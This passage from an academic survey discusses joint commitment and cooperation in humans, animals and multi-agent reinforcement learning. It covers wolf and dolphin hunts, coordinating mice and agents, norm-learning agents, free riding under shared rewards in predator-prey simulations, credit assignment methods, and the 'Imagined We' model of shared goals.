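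A designer could add such a loss to a reward function, so this account is easier to reconcile with reward maximisation than Gilbert's is. Michael and colleagues compare the expected guilt of letting someone down to the fine in a contract, since both make leaving less attractive.

Gilbert could answer that Victor may feel committed to Carla without owing her anything. People also feel pressure from expectations they have a right to disappoint, and the two conditions don't distinguish these from expectations they must honour. Michael and colleagues accept the distinction, but they want to explain what people feel and do, and they point to signs that the full concept of a promise develops late. In a study of 5- to 10-year-olds, only the oldest group, aged nine and a half on average, thought missing a swimming trip was naughtier after agreeing to go. If much younger children act as if committed,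 they probably do so on a simpler basis.

### Wolves, dolphins and the bright line

Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, object to drawing a "bright line" between human joint action and everything else. They expect the abilities behind joint action to have evolved piece by piece, and other animals to have some of them.

Downes and colleagues' main evidence is group hunting. Wolves in Yellowstone National Park become more successful at hunting elk as the group grows to four, but not beyond that, because individuals in larger groups contribute less. Downes and colleagues accept that this may be opportunism. Bison are more dangerous than elk, and the observers never saw a lone wolf kill one. Success against bison rises with group size up to eleven wolves and then levels off, with no consistent sign that wolves in larger groups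 stop contributing. Groups of four or fewer are also about half as likely to start chasing bison as elk, so the wolves seem to take their group's size into account.

Dolphins divide the work more clearly. Off Hawaii, 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a tight patch, form a circle around it, and take turns darting in to feed in pairs. Off the Florida Keys, one bottlenose dolphin drives fish towards a line of others that wait to catch them. Before it starts, the driver whistles differently than at other times.

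The bison hunts are weaker evidence than they seem. An extra wolf helps little against elk but a lot against bison, so self-interested wolves that split the catch could free ride when hunting elk and work hard when hunting bison. The dolphins' separate roles and signals are harder to explain this way, although trained agents can also learn both.

Downes and colleagues also argue that if cooperation drove the growth of human intelligence, as many accounts of human evolution hold, acting together can't have already required that intelligence. This is a good reason to expect simpler forms of joint action, and Tomasello's two evolutionary steps partly allow for it. But Tomasello also counts joint attention and joint commitment as uniquely human, and Downes and colleagues think wolf and dolphin hunts cast doubt on this claim. That goes too far for joint commitment, because data on how many wolves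 joined a hunt and whether it succeeded don't show how a pack treats a member that quits.

Defenders of a sharp distinction can say that philosophers and biologists are explaining different things. Downes and colleagues grant that this may be true, but reply that someone still has to work out which abilities the animals use.

### Mice and agents that learn to wait

An experiment with mice offers more control. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Science*, 2026), Jiang, Gu and colleagues trained 38 pairs of mice to poke their noses into two ports at nearly the same time. A transparent divider with holes separated the partners. If they poked within a set time window of each other, both got water; otherwise neither did. Over 30 daily sessions, the window shrank from 3 seconds to 0.75.

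By the end, 76% of the pairs coordinated better than chance. They had learned to approach the partner's side, to wait there if the partner was late, and to touch noses through the divider just before poking. Three control experiments rule out simpler explanations:

- With an opaque divider, coordination fell sharply, so the mice weren't relying on a learned rhythm.
- When each mouse got water for any poke of its own, coordination was no better than chance.
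- When only the second mouse had to match its partner, while the first could poke whenever it liked, the second also did no better than chance. Copying the partner was evidently not enough, and both mice had to adjust.

Jiang and colleagues also switched off neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. Switching them off for one second before a poke reduced successful coordination, but doing so afterwards did not affect the next attempt.

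They then gave a similar task to ten pairs of artificial agents. Each agent had its own recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and learned separately with PPO, a standard actor-critic method. Agents received a reward of 4 for a joint poke within two time steps, and lost 0.5 for a miss and 0.1 for every step. The ports moved between trials, so agents couldn't succeed by timing alone. Like the mice, the agents learned to pause or back up when the partner was far from its port. Agents trained without information about the partner learned to collect water alone but never learned to coordinate.

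The researchers tested what individual units in the networks did by removing them. Some units were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was not. Without these units, agents stopped holding back and missed more often. Other units were most active when both agents were close to their ports, and removing those cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made little difference.

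This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate closely with only the minimal architecture. Jiang and colleagues go further and call the shared principles "fundamental organizational requirements for any intelligent system engaged in real-time cooperation". Results from one species and one type of network can't establish that, especially when the researchers modelled the networks' task on the animals' task.

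Theorists of shared intention can reply more easily here that neither partner could get water alone, so neither had anything to gain by deserting the other, and the task couldn't test whether they were committed. Learning was also slow. After weeks of practice, about a quarter of the pairs were still performing at chance, whereas two people who could agree on a signal would presumably succeed within minutes.

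### What does a person such as I do here?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, remove reward from the account altogether. This is a striking change, since Leibo also led the work on selfish agents in the Gathering game. In the new theory a person's brain contains something like a large language model, which has learned from a culture how its members talk and behave. The person decides by completing a pattern:

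1. An observation arrives, in a form that words could express.
2. It calls up related memories.
3. The model uses both to answer two questions, "what kind of situation is this?" and "what kind of person am I?"
4. With these answers in view, it completes a third, about how someone like that usually acts in such circumstances. The person does whatever the answer describes.
5. The episode goes into memory.

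The model samples an action a from p(a | z), where z is everything currently in view and p is the distribution the model has learned to predict. A Q-learner would instead choose the available action with the highest value.

Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, or the banana if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him. Remembering that apples are forbidden has the same effect, but it also changes what she does on many other occasions. If she recalls a rule often enough, it becomes part of the model itself, and she follows it without thinking of it.

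For Leibo and colleagues, a sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. A behaviour is a norm when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it. Following a norm therefore doesn't require people to work out what their partner thinks. On this account, Paul keeps hold of his end of the table because people don't walk off and leave someone else holding it. If he did, the neighbour in the hall might object, as in Tomasello's account.

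The successor paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), treats even rational calculation as a norm that some communities expect in some situations. It does not deny that incentives affect people, but argues that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply, because a theorist who uses rewards must specify people's preferences by hand, while in the paper's theory preferences arise from experience and culture.

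The claim to simplicity is doubtful. A model trained on a culture's writings contains far more detail than a table of payoffs, so the theory leaves the training material unexplained instead of the preferences. Critics called reward maximisation empty, and the same objection applies here, because any action can be described afterwards as what such a person does in such a situation. To make real predictions, researchers have to specify the model and the context beforehand. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that because their theory starts with people who already have a culture, it explains less about how culture began, which is the question Tomasello set out to answer.

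### Agents that learn what others punish

Reward-maximising agents can also learn to respect norms. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), which led to a 2022 journal article, agents on a grid earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 berry types was poisonous. After 100 steps, the poison cut the value of each further berry to 1 point, and this delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry had harmed it.

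Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Hitting a marked agent earned the punisher 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo, with the same penalties.

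These payoffs make the norm hard to establish. Eating a harmless taboo berry is worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. An agent that can't yet recognise the mark gains from firing only if more than 20/35 of its targets, or 57%, happen to be marked. Agents therefore have to learn to recognise the mark and fire at those who carry it before they benefit from punishing, and until then they have no reason to respect the taboo.

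Agents did better when the poisonous berry was taboo than when there were no rules, because punishment came sooner than the poison's effects and was easier to connect with the berry. Adding the pointless taboo helped agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a second taboo would give agents more practice at punishing. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already shown in a formal model that groups with more "silly rules" achieve higher payoffs, provided that the rules do not themselves reduce payoffs.

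The experiment supports the reward view more than the theory of appropriateness, although Köster and Leibo worked on both. The agents learned to avoid taboo berries because eating them lowered their return, and to punish offenders because doing so earned them 15 points. They also had no part in making the norm, since the environment decided which berries were taboo and marked the offenders.

### Complying, endorsing and releasing

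Theorists of shared intention can object that complying with a norm isn't the same as accepting it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, which connects norms with shared intentionality, suggests measuring the difference by how far compliance depends on outside rewards. Someone who sincerely endorses a norm wants to follow it, and wants others to follow it, for its own sake. By this measure the berry-eating agents don't endorse the norm against eating the harmless berry, because if the punishments stopped, further training should teach them to eat it again.

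It is less clear how much of human norm-following passes this test. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* attributes much enforcement to people finding familiar behaviour pleasant and unexpected behaviour unpleasant, which makes them friendlier to those who conform. A reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, raises the question of whether such a simple view would imply that fruit flies have norms too, since females copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. Leibo's definition excludes the flies unless they also sanction one another. It may also exclude Köster's agents, because they punish to earn points rather than because of precedent.

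Gilbert's further objection concerns who may cancel an obligation. If Paul stays only because of a general norm against abandoning people, the neighbour can disapprove of his leaving as much as Vera can. But of the two, only Vera can tell Paul that he may go. Leibo and colleagues could answer that people also learn a norm that whoever makes an agreement with someone may release them from it. Their theory would then cover joint commitments, but stating that norm already requires the idea of two people binding themselves to each other.

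## Whether sharing rewards leads to free riding

Paul can also let Vera down without walking off. If he keeps his hands on the table but leaves most of the weight to her, the table still reaches the top of the stairs and he saves effort. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of free riding in 1965.

Two simulations of group hunting seem to give conflicting evidence on whether trained agents free ride when they share rewards. In one, predators that shared their kills almost stopped moving. In the other, sharing led predators to take on different roles, and pairs caught more prey. In the first simulation, each predator that shared got a fraction of the reward and was penalized for its own movements, whereas in the second, each got the full reward and there was no penalty for moving.

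### Dividing one kill

In *Sharing is Not Needed*, a 2021 workshop paper, Zhao, Tang and colleagues adapted the chase that Lowe and colleagues had used to test MADDPG. In the standard version, distributed in the software library PettingZoo, predators earn 10 points each time they hit the prey. Zhao and colleagues objected that real predators benefit only from kills and spend effort on the hunt. In their version, a collision with the prey led to a kill 20% of the time, and only kills earned a reward. Each predator also incurred a cost Cᵢ = aFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the force it used to move and a is a cost ratio that the researchers varied.

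The reward for a kill was a fixed amount. Predator i's share of it depended on its distance dᵢ from the kill:

Rᵢ ∝ (dᵢ + 1 − k)⁻ˢ

Here k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, so the term in brackets equals 1 for a predator right next to the prey. The exponent s is the "selfish index". Suppose one predator makes the kill and a second is one unit further away. With s = 0, each gets half the reward. With s = 2, the terms are 1 and 2⁻² = 0.25, so the killer gets 80%. With s = 10,000, the highest of the seven values tested, the killer gets almost all of it, so the reward is effectively individual.

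The index describes how the environment divides the kill, not what each predator maximises. Zhao and colleagues call predators with s = 0 "unselfish", but each one still maximised its own share minus its own costs.

In groups of two to six, highly selfish predators made steadily more kills per episode as group size increased, while the number stayed level or fell for predators that shared kills evenly. Faster prey escaped more often from every kind of group, and the most selfish predators did best at every prey speed. Movement costs hurt predators that shared evenly the most. At a cost ratio of 0.01, they earned nothing and hardly moved, while the selfish predators still hunted well at the highest ratio, 0.03.

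Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an even split could preserve good hunting once predators had learned it. They trained groups on individual reward for 60,000 episodes, then for another 60,000 on either the same reward or an even split. Kills fell significantly under the even split, both with a cost ratio of 0.02 and with no movement cost.

They conclude that sharing rewards is neither necessary nor sufficient for modelling how animals hunt together. They think this supports Tomasello's account, in which chimpanzees join group hunts for selfish reasons. Sharing the meat might then be a by-product of the hunt.

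### Giving every hunter the full reward

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) modified the same chase in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. They put one, two or three predators in a small square arena with one prey and no obstacles. Each predator learned independently from the agents' positions and velocities, using a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. A catch earned 1 point and leaving the arena lost 1 point, but movement carried no penalty. Under individual reward, only the predator that made the catch got the point, while under shared reward every predator got a full point.

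A single predator that could accelerate at least as fast as the prey succeeded 99% of the time, so it hardly needed partners. When the researchers cut the predators' acceleration to 80% of the prey's, single predators rarely succeeded, and the success rate rose with each additional predator.

More predators would catch more prey even if they ignored one another. If one predator succeeds with probability h, then n predators acting independently succeed with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For example, if one succeeds 10% of the time, two would succeed 19% of the time and three 27%. The slow groups did much better than this formula predicts, except for pairs with individual reward.

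In pairs with individual reward, both predators ran after the prey, whereas in pairs with shared reward, one chased while the other blocked the prey's escape. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each agent spent its time. With individual reward, the two predators' maps correlated with the prey's at 0.83 and 0.78. With shared reward, the correlations were 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker. In one example, a pair with shared reward caught the prey in 3 seconds, while a pair with individual reward that started from the same positions still hadn't caught it after 30.

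The sharing pairs, in which one predator stayed in one area while its partner ran, were more successful than the pairs in which both chased. The predator that stayed, called the blocker, must therefore have contributed, although it may look like a free rider. In sharing groups of three, blockers made more catches than chasers did. Tsutsui and colleagues also wrote a simple program for a pair in which one predator chases and the other often waits near the top or bottom of the arena. This pair succeeded in 74.4% of hunts, which lasted 12.9 seconds on average.

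The advantage of sharing rewards disappeared with three predators, which did about equally well with shared or individual rewards. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the small arena is one reason, because predators hunting for themselves can still trap the prey between the arena's edges and one another's paths. In both simulations, a group could hunt well without sharing rewards.

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that agents can hunt in complementary roles without a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and want. They narrowed an initially broader claim after reviewers pointed out that the networks might contain an implicit model of the partner's behaviour. In the public reviews, reviewers also objected that the arena was very simple and that every agent could see everything in it, so harder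 hunts might still require more complex thinking. The predators coped with unfamiliar prey, however. When ten people steered the prey with a joystick, success again rose with the number of predators.

### What one hunter's effort is worth

Suppose five hunters are after prey worth 10. If one of them makes an effort, the chance of a kill rises by 0.1, but that hunter loses 0.5. The effort adds 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the expected catch, so the group gains overall. Under an equal split, the hunter's share of this increase is 1.0/5 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 it loses, so it does better by resting. If every hunter gets the full reward, the hunter's expected reward rises by 1.0, which is more than it loses, so it does better by making the effort.

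The equal split is a five-player prisoner's dilemma if each hunter's effort adds 0.1 however many others are working. When all five work, each expects 0.5 × 10/5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A hunter who rests while the other four work expects 0.4 × 10/5 = 0.8 and leaves them with 0.3 each. If everyone reasons this way, nobody works, so nobody eats. In a group of n, a hunter's effort returns 1/n to that hunter. This equals the 0.5 cost of working in a pair and is less than the cost in any larger group, which fits the finding that larger groups of even sharers did no better.

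The effort is also worthwhile under the common reward of standard cooperative MARL, where it raises every agent's reward by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues found therefore concerns a split reward with private costs, not a common reward. The workshop paper and the thesis mistakenly treat the two as the same. Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), which announced the results of Tsutsui and colleagues, also confused them. It described the predators' reward as "to be divided among the group", although each predator got a full point.

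Individual reward can encourage too much effort. Suppose that a kill is worth 10 and that working raises a hunter's own chance of making the kill by 0.15, of which 0.05 comes from kills that others would have made. Under individual reward, the hunter gains 1.5 from working, but the group gains only 1.0. A selfish hunter would therefore work even if the effort carried a penalty of 1.2, which would leave the group worse off. Zhao and colleagues measured performance by the number of kills and didn't subtract the effort, so a wasteful race for the prey would have improved the selfish predators' results.

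The success of Tsutsui's predators also depended on movement carrying no penalty. Their discount factor was 0.9 for each tenth of a second, so a catch three seconds away was worth only 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. If every step had carried a penalty of 0.01, the discounted penalty for three seconds of running would have been about 0.10. Even a lone predator certain of its catch would then have done better to stand still. Idle hunters are therefore not always free riders. The evidence for free riding in the other simulation is stronger because selfish predators kept hunting at penalties that stopped predators that shared rewards evenly.

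### Whether the hunters left an equilibrium

The workshop paper and Zhao's thesis describe the same collapse in incompatible ways. According to the paper, successful hunting under shared rewards is not an equilibrium. The thesis states that the agents "abandoned the optimal Nash equilibrium" of hunting together and ended up in a worse one, in which no agent moves.

With the numbers above, the paper is right, because each hunter gains by resting whatever the others do. The thesis would be right about a hunt that needs everyone, which is a five-player stag hunt. Suppose the chance of a kill is 0.5 if all five work and zero otherwise. A hunter who quits while the others work loses 0.5 × 10/5 = 1.0 and saves only 0.5, so working together is an equilibrium. Resting together is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who starts working while the others rest loses 0.5 and gains nothing.

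These two cases call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, what a hunter gains by resting has to change. In the stag hunt, trusting each other to work would be enough, and team reasoning would lead the hunters to the better equilibrium.

The retraining experiment doesn't show which case applies. To test for an equilibrium, researchers would have to fix the policies of all but one predator and check whether that predator could gain by changing its own. Zhao and colleagues retrained the predators together, so a group might have moved away from an equilibrium even though no predator could have gained by changing its policy alone.

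Weng and Lee (2026) report such drift in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation In Shared-policy Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They found that ordinary exploration can make cooperation collapse even where full cooperation is a stable equilibrium and yields the highest reward. They attribute the collapse to the combination of a network shared by all agents and each agent's partial view. This cause can't apply to Zhao's experiment, because MADDPG gives each predator its own network, but the result shows that a collapse in training is poor evidence about equilibria.

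The retraining without movement costs is more informative. Zhao and colleagues point out that the only motive for free riding is to avoid individual costs, and here there were none. Without costs, an even split is equivalent to a common reward, so any change that benefits one predator benefits them all. Kills still fell, which free riding can't explain. It is more likely that the predators had trouble learning from a shared reward.

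### Working out who helped

When agents share a reward, each receives the same amount whether it helped, got in the way or did nothing, so it has to learn from experience what its own actions contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Most of the agents in the hidden-gift task failed to solve it.

A rough calculation shows how much harder it can be to learn from a common reward. Suppose that a hunter's partners make the kill in 35% of hunts. The hunter makes the kill itself in 5% of hunts if it rests and in 15% if it works, so its effort raises the group's success rate from 40% to 50%. If a kill is worth 10, effort adds an average of 1.0 per hunt to the hunter's reward, whether it is rewarded for every kill or only for its own. But if it is rewarded for every kill, most of the variation in its reward comes from whether its partners make a kill. The hunter would then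 need about 200 hunts with effort and 200 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. If it is rewarded only for its own kills, about 70 of each are enough. Both figures assume that the partners' behaviour stays the same throughout, although learning agents change their behaviour as they learn.

Individual reward is easier to learn from, but it doesn't reward agents for helping. For example, a blocker that turns the prey towards its partner gets nothing if the partner makes the catch. This is probably why Tsutsui's pairs developed blockers only under shared reward.

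The choice of algorithm may also matter. MADDPG's critics take every agent's actions as input, which should help distinguish one predator's contribution from another's. But Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared centralised with independent Q-learning in a predator-prey grid world with limits on speed and stamina, and found no consistent advantage for centralised learning. Independent learners often did better, even when the agents could observe everything. The hunting simulations differ in their algorithms, group sizes and arenas as well as in their rewards, so reward sharing may not account for all of the difference in their results. A cleaner test would train predators with one algorithm in one arena and vary only how they share rewards.

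Other methods try to divide the credit explicitly. *Multi-UAV Cooperative Hunting in Obstructed Environments via a Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, which deals with hunting by drones, describes two of them. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) learn a separate value Qᵢ for each agent's action and assume that the team's value is their sum:

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each agent can then choose the action with the highest value of its own. The drawback is that a sum can't represent some kinds of teamwork. Suppose that two hunters succeed, for a value of 1, only if one chases and the other blocks. The values of the two successful combinations must add up to 2:

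[Q₁(chase) + Q₂(block)] + [Q₁(block) + Q₂(chase)] = 2

If both chase or both block, they fail, so the values of those combinations must add up to 0:

[Q₁(chase) + Q₂(chase)] + [Q₁(block) + Q₂(block)] = 0

The left-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so no set of values satisfies both equations. A second method, QMIX, combines the individual values with a neural network instead of adding them, but it requires that a higher individual value never lowers the team's value. QMIX therefore can't represent this case either, because blocking helps when the partner chases and hurts when the partner also blocks. In an actual hunt, the predators' positions can break the tie over who chases and who blocks. In Tsutsui's hand-written program, each predator checks which of them is closer to the prey before it picks a role.

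### Private costs in human groups

People nearly always bear the burden of their own actions alone. Vera can't feel the ache in Paul's arms when he lifts. Food that one person eats is gone for everyone else, so people who share a catch equally are in the position of Zhao's even sharers. Agents trained on a common reward have no such incentive to free ride. To this extent the experiment supports the thesis, since standard cooperative training leaves out a problem that human partners have to solve.

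Free riding can occur even when nobody has to divide anything, if each helper alone bears the burden of helping. Suppose five campers are trying to drive off a bear, and safety is worth 10 to each of them. If one camper's help raises the chance of success by 0.1, it is worth 1.0 to that camper and 5.0 to the group. If the burden of helping is equivalent to a loss of 2 for that camper, the group would still want the help, but a self-interested camper would not give it.

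Groups can also change how they divide the benefit. If the five hunters share only among those who worked, each worker expects 0.5 however many others join in, and a hunter who rests expects nothing. This makes working worthwhile without changing what the hunters care about. But someone has to know who worked, so people face the credit assignment problem too. Zhao's index used closeness to the kill, which measures contribution poorly because a blocker on the far side of the arena would get very little credit.

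Zhao and colleagues mention other solutions from theories of human cooperation, including punishment of cheats, commitment, fairness and accountability. Their predators could only move, so the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising agents would still free ride if they could punish or exclude an idle partner. Punishing also takes effort, so an agent may prefer to leave it to others. Köster's berry-eating agents learned to punish, but the environment rewarded them for it.

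## Whether learners can hold to one common goal

Hunters who are all willing to work can still fail if they chase different animals. If three hunters each pick at random between two equally good prey, all three will pick the same one only a quarter of the time. With four prey, this falls to one time in sixteen. Once they agree, they also have to stay with their choice while other prey run past.

*Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) studied how people solve this problem without speaking, and compared them with two kinds of artificial hunter. One kind learned from a common reward, and the other followed a model called Imagined We. Zhao later proposed this model as a way to bridge the gap between MARL and human cooperation.

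### How Imagined We works

The model borrows Gilbert's idea that people who are jointly committed to a goal act as a single body would. No such body exists, so each hunter imagines one. This imagined agent, "we", has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own and moves all the hunters as its limbs. Everyone in the hunting game can see everything, so a hunter is uncertain only about which prey "we" is after. It keeps a probability for each prey and repeats five steps:

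1. It draws one prey at random according to these probabilities and treats it as the goal of "we".
2. It plans how all the hunters should move to catch that prey.
3. It carries out its own part of the plan and expects the others to carry out theirs.
4. It observes how everyone actually moved.
5. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

For a goal G and a joint action A, the update is

P(G | A) ∝ P(A | G) · P(G)

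P(G) is the probability the hunter assigned to goal G before the move. P(A | G) is the probability that the hunters would have moved as they did if G were the common goal. The hunter multiplies the two for each prey and scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose there is one prey on the left and one on the right. A hunter chasing the left prey moves left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, because cutting off an escape sometimes means going the other way. The reverse holds for the right prey. At first, every hunter gives each prey a probability of 0.5 of being the common goal. Red and Green happen to draw the left prey as their goal and move left, while Blue draws the right prey and moves right. If the left prey were the common goal, these movements would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If the right prey were the common goal, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.2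 × 0.8 = 0.032. Each hunter therefore raises the probability that the left prey is the common goal to 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

Blue saw the same movements as the others, so it will now probably draw the left prey too. Suppose all three draw it and move left. This has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the left prey is the goal and 0.2³ = 0.008 if the right prey is. The second update gives

(0.512 × 0.8) / (0.512 × 0.8 + 0.008 × 0.2) ≈ 0.996

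A chance majority has become a near-certainty in two steps. If two of the hunters then swerve right for a moment, the probability that the left prey is the goal falls only to about 0.985. This steadiness resembles commitment, although each hunter draws its goal again at every step and has no rule against changing it. The update also doesn't depend on how attractive a prey is, so a slower prey that wanders past won't draw the hunters away unless their own movements begin to suggest that "we" has switched.

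Gold and Sugden's team reasoners need a single best combination of actions, and there isn't one when two prey are equally good. In Imagined We, the hunters guess at a common target, watch one another and settle on one prey as they go.

Agents can also use Bayes' rule to cooperate without assuming a "we". In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator infers what others value from their behaviour. The more confident it is that a partner cooperates the same way it does, the more weight it gives that partner's payoff. It works out whom to cooperate with, whereas Imagined We agents assume cooperation and work out what the team is doing.

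### Three hunters and up to four prey

Tang and colleagues put 33 students in teams of three. Each student used a game controller to move a coloured disc, and the team chased one, two or four computer-controlled "stags". The stags were faster than the students' discs, so the students had to work together to chase one stag at a time. The team earned a point whenever any student's disc touched a stag. Each team played 20 rounds with each number of stags.

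Tang and colleagues used MADDPG to train both the Imagined We hunters' planner and the baseline hunters. They trained the planner on hunts with a single stag and used it for every number of stags, but trained the baseline hunters separately for each number. With one stag, the two kinds of hunter were identical. Tang and colleagues describe the baseline's reward as an even split, but all the baseline hunters had the same reward function, so it was a common reward. None of them could gain at the others' expense, which rules out the free riding that Zhao and colleagues found under private costs.

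The three kinds of team compared as follows:

| | People | Imagined We | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points as stags increased | highest with four | no significant change | fell with two, and again with four |
| Share of long touches, with two or four stags | largest | middle | smallest |
| Spread of touches over two stags | middle | narrowest | widest |
| Spread of touches over four stags | wide | about the same as people | narrowest |

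The clearest result is that extra stags lowered the baseline's points but not those of people or Imagined We, even though the baseline had trained with extra stags.

A long touch lasted three or more time steps, which suggests that the hunters had cornered the stag and not just brushed against it. Nobody had told the people or trained the models to make touches last. Tang and colleagues see the people's long touches as a sign that they cared about the quality of their cooperation. But people also know what hunting is and may have felt that a stag that got away didn't count, whereas the models had learned only from touches.

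The last two rows fit the paper's conclusions less well. Tang and colleagues measured the spread of touches by its entropy, which is zero if all are on one stag and highest if they are evenly divided. They treat low entropy as a sign that the hunters agreed on a goal. By that measure, when there were four stags, the baseline hunters agreed more than people did. Yet the paper's discussion describes the baseline as having much lower goal consistency.

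Entropy is a doubtful measure of agreement. It is high for a team that corners one stag together and then another, because the team's touches are spread over both, but it is zero for a team whose members each chase a different stag if only one member ever makes contact. The baseline's falling score is better evidence that coordination among its hunters got worse, though it doesn't show in what way.

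Tang and colleagues also simulated mixed teams by replacing one person in recordings of the human games with an artificial hunter and replaying everyone else's movements unchanged. With an Imagined We hunter, the team touched the stags in proportions much closer to the original human team's than it did with a baseline hunter. The Imagined We hunter could evidently tell which stag the people were after. But the recorded people couldn't respond to it and the recorded stags couldn't dodge it, so the simulation tested whether it could follow people, not whether it could cooperate with them.

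With four stags, people also scored higher than Imagined We. Tang and colleagues suggest that when two people had a stag under control, the third may have gone after another. For example, if three hunters on one stag make 10 touches, but two make 9 while the third makes 2 elsewhere, they score 11 by splitting up. Imagined We always treats the three hunters as one group with one goal, so it can't split them up. Bayesian Delegation, a 2021 model by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to allowing this. Its agents cook together, infer which part of the recipe each of the others is working on, and decide whether to help with that part or do something else.

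### Live teams and observers

A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), varied the speed of the prey as well as their number, and counted catches separately from touches. In an example trial from its published data, the team touched the four prey 118, 3, 5 and 2 times, but made all 15 of its catches on the first. Unlike hunters trained on a shared reward, people and Imagined We hunters kept performing well by committing to a single prey, however many there were and however fast they moved.

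In a second experiment, people watched hunts and rated how much each hunter had contributed. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and Imagined We teams, including those far from the prey. Observers thus credited hunters in the position of Tsutsui's blockers. The ratings show that the hunting looked like teamwork, but they are weaker evidence about what produced it, since people readily see intentions in shapes moving on a screen.

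The third experiment put people and artificial hunters in the same live game, which removes the main weakness of the replayed recordings. Teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams and gave people a similar experience. Replacing more of the people with reward-sharing hunters made performance and experience worse.

Demonstration videos for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* show how this happened. In one, two people began chasing the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different one. One of the people then gave up on the joint chase, and all three ended up chasing different prey. In another video, an Imagined We hunter also made a mistake. It first chased the same prey as one person, then switched to another just as the second person joined that chase, but it later returned to the prey that both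 people were chasing.

These results are good evidence that a partner who works out what the team is doing and joins in is better than one who doesn't. The 2025 study goes further, concluding that people cooperate through a joint commitment that enforces a single goal, and not simply because sharing rewards motivates them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that people in the 2022 study did best by sometimes splitting up. It also depends on whether the two models were compared fairly.

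### What Imagined We has from the start

The two models differ in much more than whether they have a concept of "we". An Imagined We hunter starts with a list of the possible goals and the rule that the team pursues one at a time. The MADDPG baseline has to learn from its rewards that the prey are alternatives, that hunting one together earns more, and how to tell which one the others have picked. Imagined We also carries its probabilities from step to step, whereas MADDPG's original actors have no memory and can easily lose track of a chase their partners have begun.

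Imagined We also relies on reward maximisation. Its planner is a MADDPG policy trained on a common reward, and this policy supplies all the skill in cornering a prey. The inference about "we" only selects which prey the policy pursues. Tang and colleagues state that their model assumes cooperation, so Zhao's main complaint about MARL applies at least as strongly to the proposed remedy.

The MADDPG baseline was trained to score as many points as possible, but the Imagined We teams scored more when there were several prey. Agents with the same memory that actually maximised the common reward would have scored at least as much as Imagined We, since they could have behaved the same way. The baseline scored poorly because training failed to find a good policy, so the result doesn't show that maximising a common reward is the wrong aim. The result is even harder to generalise because, according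 to Amato, newer methods have overtaken MADDPG.

Supporters of Imagined We can reply that a good policy is of little use if no learner can find it. The Imagined We model handles two or four prey using what it learned with one, while the baseline had to be retrained for each number of prey and still did worse. People also come to a new game with expectations about goals and partners. This is a strong argument for building some structure into agents, but it doesn't establish that the structure has to be a "we".

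A fairer test would give other hunters the same planner and the same list of prey. One group could follow a fixed rule, such as chasing whichever prey is closest to the middle of the team. Hunters in another group could infer which prey each partner is chasing as an individual, then join the majority. Joining the majority would also have made Blue turn left after the first step in the two-prey example. If such hunters did as well as Imagined We, the imagined single agent would be unnecessary.

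*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) came closer to such a test with a version of Imagined We that sends signals. Two agents on a grid have to reach a target item, but only the signaller knows which item it is. Reaching it gives both agents a reward of 8, and every step by either agent reduces both rewards by 1. The signaller can walk to the target, give up, or send a signal, without penalty, that names a single colour or shape. With many items on the grid, every signal is ambiguous.

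In Imagined We, the receiver interprets an ambiguous signal by working out what would be best for the pair. Suppose the signal is "red" and there are two red items, one next to the signaller and one next to the receiver. The signaller would have fetched the item next to it itself, so the receiver goes to the other one.

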